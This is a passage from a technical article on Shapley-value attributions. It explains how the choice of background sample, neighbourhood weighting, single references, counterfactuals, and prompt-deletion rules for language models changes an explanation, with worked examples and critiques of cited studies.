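| Feature | Compared with all applications | Compared with accepted applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
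| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The middle column would suggest that the borrower's credit score, income and debts had nothing to do with the rejection. Most applications in that comparison were also rejected, so the column mainly explains how this application differs from other rejected ones. When it is compared with accepted applications, these three features account for almost a third of the difference, and the share attributed to recently opened accounts falls from about three quarters to half.

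This answers the objection well when the user has a specific comparison in mind. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what matters in the input, because Shapley attribution always requires a comparison. That person still has to choose whether to compare against accepted applicants, similar applicants or everyone, and the formula gives an exact result for each.

### Opposite effects cancel

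In the earlier model f = 2·age, an applicant aged 50 has an age attribution of 40 against a reference aged 30 and −40 against a reference aged 70. The marginal attribution is the average of the two, 0. Adding more references, split evenly between these two ages, would make us more certain of that average but would not change it.

The reply is to report the spread of the single-reference attributions as well as their mean. The standard error is not a substitute, because it falls toward zero as the sample grows, while the standard deviation of the attributions in this example stays at 40. A small standard error shows that the mean has been estimated accurately, but the mean may still be a poor summary of the attributions.

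Merrick and Taly found that, in the bike model, the hour of the day got an average attribution of only 3 rentals when measured against the full data, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet in over 60% of the comparisons with a single reference, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature. Some hours have far more rentals than the explained one and some have far fewer, so the large positive and negative attributions nearly canceled out.

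They recommend checking at least the variance and the interquartile range before relying on a mean. They also used a standard clustering algorithm to group references that gave similar attributions. The table shows three of the five features for the person in the earlier income example, who got a low score despite a high level of education.

| Share of references | Their average score | Education | Capital gains | Marital status |
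| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.70 | −0.12 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| All | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

Education raises this person's score compared with 28% of the references and lowers it sharply compared with the 2.1% in the fifth row, although on average it seems not to matter. The average for capital gains is also misleading, because nearly all of the −0.03 comes from 4.4% of the references, people whose high capital gains gave them scores close to 1. Compared with the other references, capital gains make almost no difference to this person's score.

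A user of Kernel SHAP can get this breakdown without any more model calls by keeping the outputs for each background row separate and fitting one regression per row. However, the reader then has to interpret five sets of attributions instead of one, and someone has to decide how many groups to use.

### Distant references and neighborhoods

A background sample drawn from the whole population usually contains many inputs that look nothing like the one being explained. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, argue that this hides how the model behaves near the explained input. Their example is a model with two features:

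$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0 \\ -x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the features are independent and standard normal, and the second feature is 2 in the explained input. The output is then 8 whenever the first feature is positive. The average output is 0.5 with both features absent, 2 with only one present, and 8 with both. The first feature therefore gets ½(2 − 0.5) + ½(8 − 2) = 3.75.

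The first feature gets an attribution of 3.75 whether its value is 0.01 or 3, because half of the references have a negative first feature either way. At 0.01, a tiny change in the feature would move the output from 8 to −4, while at 3 only a large change would have any effect.

Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, gives more weight to references that resemble the explained input. For each coalition S, it replaces the ordinary average with

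$$v_{\text{near}}(S) = \frac{\sum_k d_k\, f\bigl(x_S, r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_k d_k}, \qquad d_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D\bigl(x_{\bar S}, r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2}{h^2}\right)$$

D is the distance between the explained input and reference k on the absent features, and h is a bandwidth like the one Aas and colleagues use. A very large h again gives the ordinary marginal attributions. In the example above, if h is small and the first feature is 3, nearly all the weight goes to references where that feature is also positive, so its attribution falls toward zero.

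In two real datasets, comparing an input with similar cases instead of all cases reversed the sign of an attribution. For a very warm day, temperature raised the predicted number of bike rentals relative to all days but lowered it relative to similar days. For a Boston district where 18.76% of residents had low socioeconomic status, that percentage lowered the predicted home value relative to all districts but raised it relative to similar ones.

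Ghalebikesabi and colleagues support these results with correlations from the data. Temperature and rentals correlate at 0.47 over all days, but at −0.08 among days with nearly the same temperature as the day being explained. The Boston variable and home values correlate at −0.76 overall, but at 0.15 among similar districts. The sign changes agree with the new attributions, but both local correlations are weak, and they describe the data rather than the model. Running the model on slightly warmer and cooler versions of the same day would be a more direct test.

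There is better evidence that the method makes composite inputs more realistic. Classifiers trained to tell real inputs from composites did much worse when the bandwidth was small. The researchers also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues, using a model that predicted reoffending from race alone but switched to an unrelated column when an input looked artificial. When they explained its output for ten people, race got a larger share of the credit than under Kernel SHAP, and the unrelated column had no effect.

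### What a neighborhood costs

The user now has to choose a distance and a bandwidth. Distances become less meaningful as the number of features grows, and in tests by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, the choice of bandwidth made less difference on datasets with more features. As with the conditional estimates, a small bandwidth also adds noise, especially for unusual inputs with few neighbors. They suggest choosing the bandwidth so that the nearest 25% of references get no more than 75% of the weight. At that limit, 100 rows give about as much precision as 43 equally weighted ones, if the weight is spread evenly among the nearest 25 rows and evenly among the other 75.

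As the bandwidth shrinks, the attributions go to zero because the references become almost identical to the explained input. Their sum also changes with the bandwidth because it equals the model's output for that input minus the weighted average output over the neighborhood. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues therefore recommend rescaling the attributions before comparing them across bandwidths, and plotting them over a range of bandwidths instead of reporting only one. These plots need no extra model calls because only the weights change.

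Another drawback of the formula is that it can give a nonzero attribution to a feature the model ignores. In the earlier example, the model outputs a and ignores b, an exact copy of a. The explained input is (1, 1), and the references are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose that each absent feature on which a reference differs from the explained input halves that reference's weight. With both features absent, the weights are 1/4 and 1, so the average output is 0.8. With b present and a absent, the weights are 1/2 and 1, so the average is 2/3. Adding b first therefore lowers the value by about 0.13, and adding it after a changes nothing, so b's attribution is the average of the two, about −0.07.

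This happens because the weights change with the coalition. If each reference had one fixed weight, based on all its features, the result would be a weighted average of single-reference attributions. In the example, b would get 0 and a would get 0.2. A user can therefore use fixed weights to focus on a neighborhood of the input without crediting features the model does not use.

Favoring nearby references also conflicts with the contrastive defense. In the income example, 55.3% of the references were similar to the explained person and had similarly low scores. Merrick and Taly call this group irrelevant, since comparing two people with the same low score does little to explain why the score is low. Neighbourhood SHAP would tend to give this group the most weight. That suits someone who wants to know how this case differs from similar ones, but the person in the example would probably learn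 more from references with high scores.

### When no suitable sample exists

All the replies so far assume that the user has a collection of other inputs. A lender has its past applications, but an applicant who can only query the lender's model doesn't have them, and the lender may be unable to share them for privacy reasons. The applicant could use a public dataset of borrowers instead, but that would compare the application with a different population.

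Outside researchers cannot recompute the fraud attributions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* because the paper uses a proprietary set of card payments with 54 features. It releases its code and records of how people reviewed cases, but not the payments.

A new product or a newly written document may have no earlier inputs to sample. Someone could generate artificial ones, but the attributions would then depend on the kinds of inputs the generator tends to produce. A larger sample would only estimate the average for that generator more precisely. Choosing accepted applicants, near neighbors or inputs with average scores doesn't help either, because each requires a larger collection to select from. In these cases, it may be more sensible to use one reference that the user can inspect and justify.

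### Do people make better decisions with these explanations?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested whether the choice of references affects the people who use the explanations. It compared eight rules for handling absent features in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, only five of whom were professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's score and, except in control cases, a chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They did not know which rule produced the chart. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

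The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than with no explanation. For clarity, it means higher odds than the average for all explanations.

| Rule for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reference of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Single reference of feature means | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
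| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Generated inputs with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Rows with selected model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No rule reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the marginal rule, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.53 to 1.09, which is consistent with either a small benefit or considerable harm.

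The paper highlights three rules that raised confidence: the conditional rule, the generated inputs and the single reference of means. It warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry, but the reported effects do not show whether explanations made people more likely to follow a wrong score. The abstract's statement that explanations consistently increased confidence is also too broad, because the estimate for the marginal rule, which Kernel SHAP normally uses, is compatible with no change.

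These results give little reason to prefer either a single reference or many. Using the means as a single reference and using the marginal rule gave almost equally clear explanations, and the difference in accuracy was well within the noise. The choice of single reference mattered more. Participants were much more likely to find the explanations confusing when the reference was all zeros, possibly because zero is unrealistic for many of the features.

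The last rule in the table is the closest to the contrastive defense because it restricts the references to rows with chosen model outputs, much as Merrick and Taly restricted theirs to accepted applications. This rule gave the most concentrated attributions of the eight, but participants rated it confusing, so a narrower comparison is not necessarily easier to understand. This result is not a fair test of the defense, because the participants didn't choose the contrast or know when it had changed.

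### What to disclose

Whoever picks the background sample can influence the result. Sarpong and Commey accept this dependence because different references correspond to different questions. They consider it a failure only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present a reference-dependent attribution as canonical.

They offer their ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Several items concern background data. Authors should say whether they used one reference or a distribution. For a single reference, they should give its values or explain how they chose it. For a distribution, they should say where the rows came from and how many they used. They should also state the value function, the method for sampling coalitions, the random seeds and, where feasible, estimates of the variance. Under a separate item, they should report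 known weaknesses that apply to the case, such as correlated features.

One of the checklist's own examples describes a credit model explained with Tree SHAP, using 1,000 references from the training data, and reports exact computation with no sampling error. The computation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but if they are a random sample standing in for a larger training set, the attributions still vary with the draw, which is easy to miss. For the model that adds 2 points per year of age, the age attribution has a standard error of about 0.95 points with 1,000 rows.

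The checklist also does not explicitly include the spread of attributions across references. A study of the bike model could report its background sample, value function and confidence interval in full and still leave readers thinking that the hour of the day hardly mattered. Adding the interquartile range for each feature would take one more table column and would show how much the hour's attribution varies.

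## Explaining one input against one fixed reference

Kernel SHAP can run with a background sample of one row. There is then nothing to average over, but the choice of coalitions, the weights and the regression stay the same. Herren and colleagues treat a single reference as a distribution that puts all its probability on one point.

### What a single reference gains

With one fixed reference, the user doesn't need a dataset. For example, an applicant who can only query a lender's model could use a friend's accepted application as the reference.

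Each coalition also takes one model call instead of one per background row. With ten features, 1,024 calls cover every coalition, compared with 102,400 for 100 background rows. The attributions are then exact, with no noise from sampling background rows or coalitions. Anyone who uses the same deterministic model, input and reference will get the same numbers.

Using a single reference can also reduce the number of coalitions to evaluate. A feature that has the same value in both inputs cannot change any composite input, so we can leave it out. If the friend's application differs in only seven of twenty features, exact attributions take 2⁷ = 128 model calls instead of about a million. The user could read through all 128 composite applications and see which combinations changed the score.

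Finally, the comparison is easy to state. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), so they explain why this application scored, say, 12 points lower than the friend's. Herren and colleagues consider single-reference attributions perhaps the most intuitive kind, but add that the choice of reference is crucial. They cite a Google white paper that suggests using a single reference only when there is an "informative reference" to compare with.

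### A matching feature always gets zero

If feature i has the same value in the explained input and the reference, adding it to a coalition leaves the composite input unchanged:

$$x_i = r_i \;\Rightarrow\; v_r(S \cup \{i\}) = v_r(S) \text{ for every } S \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i = 0$$

This holds whatever the model does with the feature, which is why b got an attribution of zero against the reference (0, 1, 0) in the earlier example. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 50 points from the score of anyone without a guarantor, and the data codes "no guarantor" as 0. Against an all-zeros reference, the missing guarantor gets no credit for the lower score, because the reference has no guarantor either.

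Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, call this the zero-baseline insensitivity problem. One proposed remedy is to use the data row furthest from the explained input as the reference, measured by the sum of absolute feature differences. This requires a dataset and a new reference for each explained input, and the furthest row may still match the input on some features.

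A larger background sample can prevent an automatic zero attribution if some of its rows have a different value for the feature, although positive and negative attributions across rows can still cancel. With a single reference, the user can easily identify an automatic zero by checking whether the feature has the same value in the input and the reference.

An automatic zero can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a rejected loan applicant will learn more from an explanation that credits only features the applicant can change. If the reference has the applicant's own age, age gets zero credit. Watson's *Rational Shapley Values* (2022) likewise describes someone who wants a comparison only with people of a similar age and income. However, an auditor looking for age discrimination would need a reference with a different age, and could badly misread an explanation made for the applicant.

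### Zeros and means

An all-zeros reference is easy to find, but its meaning depends on how the data codes each feature. Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's output for a man, with height, weight and gender as the features. Gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data codes men as 0, and −10 if it codes men as 1, although the two versions of the model give everyone the same output. The attributions differ because the reference is a man under the first coding and a woman under the second. In both cases the reference also has zero height and zero weight, which is impossible.

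Using the feature means as the reference removes the dependence on coding. If half the population is male, gender gets −5 with either coding. But the reference is then half male and half female, which never occurs in the data, and a feature such as occupation has no natural average. An unrealistic reference does no harm in a linear model, where the means give exactly the marginal attributions. In a nonlinear model, the output for such an input may depend on how the model extrapolates.

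Calculating the means requires data, but the result is only one number per feature, which a lender could publish without releasing any applications. A zero reference may also depend on data, because many users standardise their features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, after which zero represents the mean.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared both references with six other rules in a deletion test, which removes features in order of their attributions and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. Lower scores are better. The zero reference scored best of the eight rules at 0.11, while the means scored 0.19, but the reported uncertainties, 0.08 and 0.13, are too large for this difference to be strong evidence that the zero reference is better. A deletion test also requires replacement values for the features it removes, which can favor explanations that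 used similar values. The study also found that standard metrics of this kind were poor predictors of how clear people found the explanations.

Other references suit particular kinds of input. Sarpong and Commey mention a blurred version of an image and a paraphrase of a sentence. A paraphrase is realistic, but if the model responds mainly to meaning, its output will hardly change, leaving little difference to explain.

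### A reference on the decision boundary

Izzo and colleagues argue that the reference should depend on how people use the model. If a lender approves applicants whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5, an output of 0.5 gives no reason to decide either way. They call this output the neutrality value and look for a reference that produces it. The attributions then explain why the applicant fell on one side of the threshold.

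But many inputs can have a neutral output. Suppose the log-odds of repayment are (income − debt − 20)/10, with both amounts in thousands. The neutral output is log-odds of 0, which is a probability of 0.5. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 50 has log-odds of −2. The table shows explanations of this result against three neutral references.

| Reference income | Reference debt | Log-odds at reference | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt |
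| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 70 | 50 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The reason for the rejection could be debt, income or both, depending on which neutral reference we choose.

To narrow the choice, Izzo and colleagues look for a reference that is equally favorable on every feature relative to the population. For each feature that raises the output, they use the value below which a fraction p of the population falls, and for each feature that lowers it, the value below which a fraction 1 − p falls. As p rises from 0 to 1, the output moves continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it passes through the neutral value. If incomes and debts are both spread evenly from 0 to 100, the reference has an income of 100p and a debt of 100(1 − p). The output is neutral at p = 0.6, which gives the middle row of the table.

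The search starts at p = 0 and raises p in small steps until the output is close enough to neutral. It needs data on the distribution of each feature, but not complete rows. Because it treats the features separately, it may combine values that rarely occur together.

This procedure works directly for a network with a single layer, whose weights show whether each feature raises or lowers the output. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have hidden layers, are harder. Izzo and colleagues break the network into many single-layer models and work backwards from the output, finding a reference for each. With two hidden layers of ten units each, this gives 100 references, which the attribution uses at the same time in different parts of the network, so the user no longer has a single reference to inspect. The search also requires the network's weights, and the computation it needs grows exponentially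 with the number of hidden layers.

They compared this method with four alternatives: all zeros, the feature means, the furthest data row, and an average over references drawn from the data. The first experiment used 100 synthetic datasets, each with five independent, normally distributed features and a nonlinear boundary between two classes. The second used data on credit card defaults, with 23 features and 29,351 observations. They reduced this dataset to a balanced sample of at least 300 observations to make one of the tests feasible. They explained MLPs and used a neutrality value of 0.5.

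That test, called ROAR, replaces the highest-ranked features of each example with their averages, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. Averaging over data rows did best on the synthetic data, followed by zeros and the neutral method, but the neutral method did best on the credit card data. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the neutral method ranks features about as well as averaging over data rows. Because ROAR retrains the model, it partly measures how useful the features are for prediction in general, rather than how the original model used them.

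The other test removed features and tracked the absolute log-odds, which are zero when the output is 0.5. Only the neutral method brought this measure steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method chooses references with an output of 0.5, so the measure has to end near zero if removed features take their reference values.

### A replacement that carries no information

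Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, looks for a replacement for each word instead of a reference for the whole input. The replacement should tell us nothing about the label:

$$p(y \mid x_i') = p(y)$$

Here y is the label and xᵢ′ is the replacement for word i. To avoid estimating p(y), Lu prefers replacements with high entropy, meaning the predicted probabilities are spread evenly over the labels. This differs from matching p(y) when some labels are more common than others. If 90% of reviews are positive, an uninformative word should leave the probability of "positive" at 90%, while the word with the highest entropy would bring it to 50%.

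A user could search for such a word without a dataset by sending candidates to the model one at a time. But a word that is neutral alone may still change a sentence, as "not" often does. Lu acknowledges that meeting the condition does not guarantee that combinations containing the replacement are uninformative.

Lu considers a full search too slow, so the experiments do not use a fixed replacement. They draw many replacements, either from other texts in the dataset or from a language model that fills the gaps, and weight them by entropy. Each sample contributes

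$$f(x_1) - \hat H(x_i')\, f(x_2)$$

to the attribution of word i. The text x₁ contains the word, x₂ contains its replacement, and Ĥ is the replacement's entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the weight applies only to the second output, a word can get credit for making no difference. If the output is 0.9 with either word and Ĥ is 0.5, the contribution is 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. The method therefore gives up the null-player property, and its attributions need not have the sum that efficiency requires.

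Lu's main example is the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a version of the language model BERT classifies as negative. The paper's "faithful" ranking of the words, from the largest contribution to this result to the smallest, is "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". Drawing replacements from the dataset identified "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words but usually misplaced "plot" and "but". Drawing them from the language model could cause similar mistakes. With the entropy weights, the rankings mostly matched the faithful one.

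Lu got the faithful ranking by asking NLP researchers for possible rankings and choosing among them with the paper's own evaluation tests. Those tests measure how the output changes when padding replaces highly ranked words. The ranking is therefore not independent evidence of how the model works, and a method that does well on the same tests is likely to agree with it.

It is also unclear whether the original attributions were wrong. The model gives "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability of being negative, compared with 3% for "plot is fun but brief", so "plot" does lower the predicted probability relative to "practice". Lu treats this as a bias caused by a poor replacement, but the attribution is also accurate for that comparison, even though few readers would ask for it.

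The main experiments covered five text datasets and two language models. The table gives results for BERT on three of the datasets, averaged over five runs with 100 samples each. Each value is the drop in the predicted label's probability when padding replaced the 20% of words with the highest attributions. A larger drop is better.

| Dataset | Drawn from dataset | With entropy weights | From language model | With entropy weights |
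| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| User requests | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The weights helped in every case, and Lu got similar results by deleting words instead of padding them. Agreement with a human reader improved less consistently. One NLP researcher ranked the words in 83 film reviews and 86 user requests. With replacements drawn from the dataset, the weights raised the rank correlation with the researcher's rankings from 0.10 to 0.23 on the reviews but left it at 0.13 on the requests.

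None of the compared methods used padding as the reference for the Shapley attributions. The entropy weights improved on ordinary averages in these experiments, but the results don't show whether a single uninformative reference would do as well.

### A nearby input with a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation changes the input slightly to get a different outcome. It might show an applicant that the lender's model would have approved a similar application with a higher income and one fewer credit card. If this second application is the reference, Shapley values divide the difference in output between income and the number of credit cards, and every unchanged feature gets zero.

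Some methods choose the nearest data row with the desired outcome, which requires a dataset. Others, such as DiCE, generate a new input by optimisation, so the user doesn't have to find an existing row. The search takes extra model calls, and someone has to specify which changes are possible.

*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) tests whether these references help find a smaller set of changes. The method first generates counterfactuals for a group of inputs and matches inputs to counterfactuals so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. It then computes Shapley attributions using the matched counterfactuals as references. Features with larger attributions are more likely to get their counterfactual values, up to a fixed number of changes. When each input has exactly one match, the attributions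 are ordinary single-reference Shapley attributions.

The experiments used four datasets, twelve types of model and five ways of generating counterfactuals. The table shows how many features the method had to change to achieve 80% of the original counterfactuals' effect on the output. In both columns, the new feature values come from the same matched counterfactuals, and only the references used to compute the attributions differ.

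| Dataset | Features | Training data as references | Matched counterfactuals as references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 9 | 5.29 | 1.70 |
| Hotel bookings | 29 | 8.55 | 2.50 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 15 | Not reached | 1.25 |
| HELOC (home loans) | 23 | Not reached | 2.35 |

Only the matched counterfactuals achieved the full effect, and they did so with 26% to 45% of the original changes. The zero-credit result helps explain why. A feature may have the same value in the explained input and its counterfactual, so that copying the value changes nothing, yet still have a large attribution against the training data. When the counterfactual is the reference, that feature's attribution is zero.

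You et al. also tested one-to-one pairs on the German credit data, where they could compute the best possible set of changes. Single-reference attribution came close to this optimum when the references were DiCE's counterfactuals, but fell further short when they were nearest neighbors. These results are good evidence for choosing a reference that fits the task, but they don't show that counterfactuals are better for other purposes, such as understanding why a score is far above average.

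Watson argues that using only the nearest counterfactual overstates how certain we can be that it is the right one. Measurement error, limited training data or an imperfect search could easily make another candidate slightly closer. Candidates that change different features would also give credit to different features.

### One comparison or an average

Chen and colleagues prefer marginal and conditional attributions because they avoid the choice of a fixed reference. An uninformative reference may not exist, and any single reference value can have an outsized effect on the result. In the loan example, switching from one neutral reference to another moved all the blame from debt to income. Averaging over many references would make the result less sensitive to each one.

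But we still have to decide which references belong in the list. The average over the three neutral references is −1 for income and −1 for debt, the same as for the middle reference alone, so it doesn't show that income's share of the blame ranges from none to all across the three. Averaging makes sense if we want to compare the applicant with a group, but it is not a good way to settle an unclear question.

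Sundararajan and Najmi accept that users have to think harder about choosing a single reference and interpreting the result. They suggest drawing references at random when no choice is compelling. Watson proposes a compromise. The user first decides which outcomes to compare with and which features to hold fixed, then averages over suitable inputs. This keeps the question specific and makes the result less dependent on one reference, but it again requires a dataset or a way to generate inputs.

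I think a single reference is the better choice when the user can say what the comparison should be before seeing any attributions. Otherwise, a lender could try all three neutral references and report whichever reason was most convenient. If several references seem equally reasonable, it is better to run each one and show the results separately. Three references need three times as many calls as one, but still far fewer than a background sample of 100 rows needs.

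## Shapley attributions for a single language-model prompt

We can shorten a prompt, unlike a row of a table. If we delete a sentence and send the rest, a language model still returns an answer, so we can compute Shapley attributions for one prompt without collecting others. However, a shortened prompt may not make sense, and the answer is text that can change from one query to the next.

### One prompt, step by step

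Suppose a prompt asks whether a restaurant review is positive or negative. The review reads "The food was cold. The staff were kind. I won't be back." The calculation has five steps:

1. Split the text into features. Here each sentence is a feature, and the question about the review stays in every prompt.
2. List the coalitions. Three features make eight.
3. For each coalition, write a prompt that contains only those sentences, in their original order.
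4. Send each prompt to the model and turn the answer into a score. Here the score is the probability that the model answers "negative".
5. Apply the Shapley formula to the eight scores.

The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Sentences present | v(S) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 0.50 |
| food | 0.80 |
| staff | 0.20 |
| back | 0.90 |
| food, staff | 0.50 |
| food, back | 0.96 |
| staff, back | 0.72 |
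| all three | 0.90 |

The food sentence adds 0.30 to an empty review, 0.30 to the staff sentence, 0.06 to the final sentence and 0.18 to the other two together. Weighting these values by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 gives an attribution of 0.22. The staff sentence gets −0.20 and the final sentence gets 0.38. The three attributions sum to 0.40, the difference in the model's output between the full review and an empty one.

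We could instead make each of the twelve words a feature. This would give more detail but require 4,096 prompts, and many of them would be fragments like "food were I back".

We also have to decide which text is never removed. If the question about the review were a feature, half the coalitions would contain no question. Keeping the question in every coalition avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how we word it.

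Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, studied this dependence with multiple-choice questions. They held the template around each question fixed and measured interactions among the words of the question and its options. Then they changed the template without changing its meaning, for example by writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". In their case studies, 60% to 80% of the strongest interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

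In one question where the answer did change, the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Shapley values divide an interaction equally among its members, so this change alone would lower each word's attribution by about 0.14. Changes in other interactions may cancel it, because a word's attribution is the sum of its shares of many interactions. The study is only indirect evidence that attributions are unstable, but it is a good reason to report the fixed text with the attributions.

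### What replaces the missing text

Deletion is one of several ways to make text absent. The table shows what each does to "The food was not good".

| Rule | When "not" is absent | When every word is absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the word | The food was good | Nothing |
| Replace it with an ellipsis | The food was … good | One or more ellipses |
| Substitute another word | The food was really good | Five other words |
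| Treat the sentence as one feature | Not possible | Nothing |

Masking replaces the missing word with a special symbol or an ellipsis. Unlike deletion, it keeps the other words in their places and signals a gap, but it still produces unnatural inputs. Some models, such as BERT, were trained with a mask token, but their training hid only about 15% of the tokens in a passage. Shapley attributions give coalitions of every size the same total weight, so they rely heavily on texts with most of their words masked. Many text generators have no mask token and process an ellipsis as ordinary punctuation, which may suggest hesitation or sarcasm.

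If a modified input is very different from the training data, the output may change because the text is strange to the model, even when the missing word hardly mattered. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Hase and colleagues on this problem, which applies to masks as much as to deletion.

Text that still reads naturally after a word is deleted is not necessarily neutral. Deleting "not" from "The food was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, which makes it a useful test of what "not" contributes. Deleting "food" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so it tests both the effect of the word "food" and the model's response to a missing noun.

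Removing larger features leaves fewer broken sentences. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) applies this idea to table rows written out as text. Deleting part of "Age: 50" could leave "Age: 0", which misstates the person's age instead of omitting it. The method therefore removes a field's name and value together, without replacing them, and keeps the surrounding instructions. The remaining fields are still correct, but the prompt as a whole can be unusual, since a model fine-tuned on rows with 14 fields may rarely have processed one with three.

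The text masker in the SHAP library uses the tokenizer's mask token if there is one and an ellipsis otherwise. Users can supply their own replacement or have the masker collapse a run of masked tokens into a single mask, so that the length of the original can't be inferred from a fully masked text. According to the documentation, the masker returns a single sample for each coalition. The resulting attribution therefore uses a single reference, the fully masked text.

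### The stripped prompt as the reference

With deletion, the reference is whatever remains when every feature is gone. Write x_S for the prompt that contains only the features in S, along with any fixed instructions. The value function is then

$$v(S) = f(x_S), \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_\varnothing)$$

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) explicitly uses the model's response to an empty string as the starting point, instead of assuming that a coalition with no features has a value of zero. This is possible because an empty string is a valid input to a language model. The method needs no dataset, and one prompt provides the value of each coalition.

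Deletion also avoids the automatic zero attributions that features get when they match an ordinary reference, because deleting a sentence always changes the prompt.

However, the stripped prompt may not be neutral. In the restaurant example, the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.50 when it received no review. Suppose it gave 0.70 instead and the other scores stayed the same. The total to explain would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, and each of the three attributions would fall by about 0.07, because the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3 in each. The staff sentence's attribution would fall from −0.20 to −0.27. Reports of attributions from deletion should therefore include the model's output for the stripped prompt.

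Using deletion also determines what the attribution measures. If a loan prompt contains "Age: 50", deleting that statement measures the effect of including it. Measuring what the model would do if the applicant were 30 requires replacing 50 with 30.

### Turning an answer into a number

The most direct score is the probability of one fixed answer, as in the restaurant example. Qin and colleagues use the answer's log-odds. The answer stays the same for every coalition, even if the model gives another answer a higher probability, so a positive attribution always means that the feature favors the fixed answer.

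This score requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A model may also split its probability between spellings of the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". Chaudhary and colleagues therefore take the ten most likely tokens, add up the probabilities of those that express the same class, and rescale the totals to sum to 1.

When token probabilities are unavailable, we can ask the model to write down a probability estimate. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut et al., 2025) does this for financial predictions. This number is convenient, but it is generated text and may not match the probability the model would assign to the answer itself.

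For open-ended answers, one can also measure how similar each coalition's answer is to the full prompt's answer. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, represent each answer by its words, giving more weight to rarer ones, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two representations. Naudot and colleagues do the same with embeddings, which are numerical representations of whole sentences produced by a small language model. Both methods work for a black-box model, and the SHAP library's wrapper for text generation also accepts a model that returns only sentences.

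Word similarity can be a poor measure of meaning. Suppose the full prompt produces "The loan is approved". Similarity based on plain word counts is 0.89 for "The loan is not approved" and 0 for "Yes, I would lend to this applicant". Embeddings should give the paraphrase a high similarity more often, although they may still place a sentence close to its negation.

Any score based on similarity also fails to show whether a coalition raises or lowers the probability of an answer. TabSHAP compares the class probabilities for a coalition with those for the full prompt, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. It subtracts the normalised divergence from 1, so identical probabilities score 1. If the full prompt gives "yes" a probability of 70%, a coalition that gives 50% scores 0.97 and one that gives 90% scores 0.95. Both score below 1, although the first lowers the probability of "yes" and the second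 raises it. Such attributions can identify text that preserves the original output, but not which answer that text supports.

### TokenSHAP and TabSHAP use different weights

Horovicz and Goldshmidt describe TokenSHAP as a way to estimate Shapley values. The method deletes tokens, scores the answers by word similarity, and gives each token the average score of the sampled coalitions that contain it minus the average score of those that don't. TabSHAP uses the same calculation, which Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge is a proxy for the exact Shapley formula.

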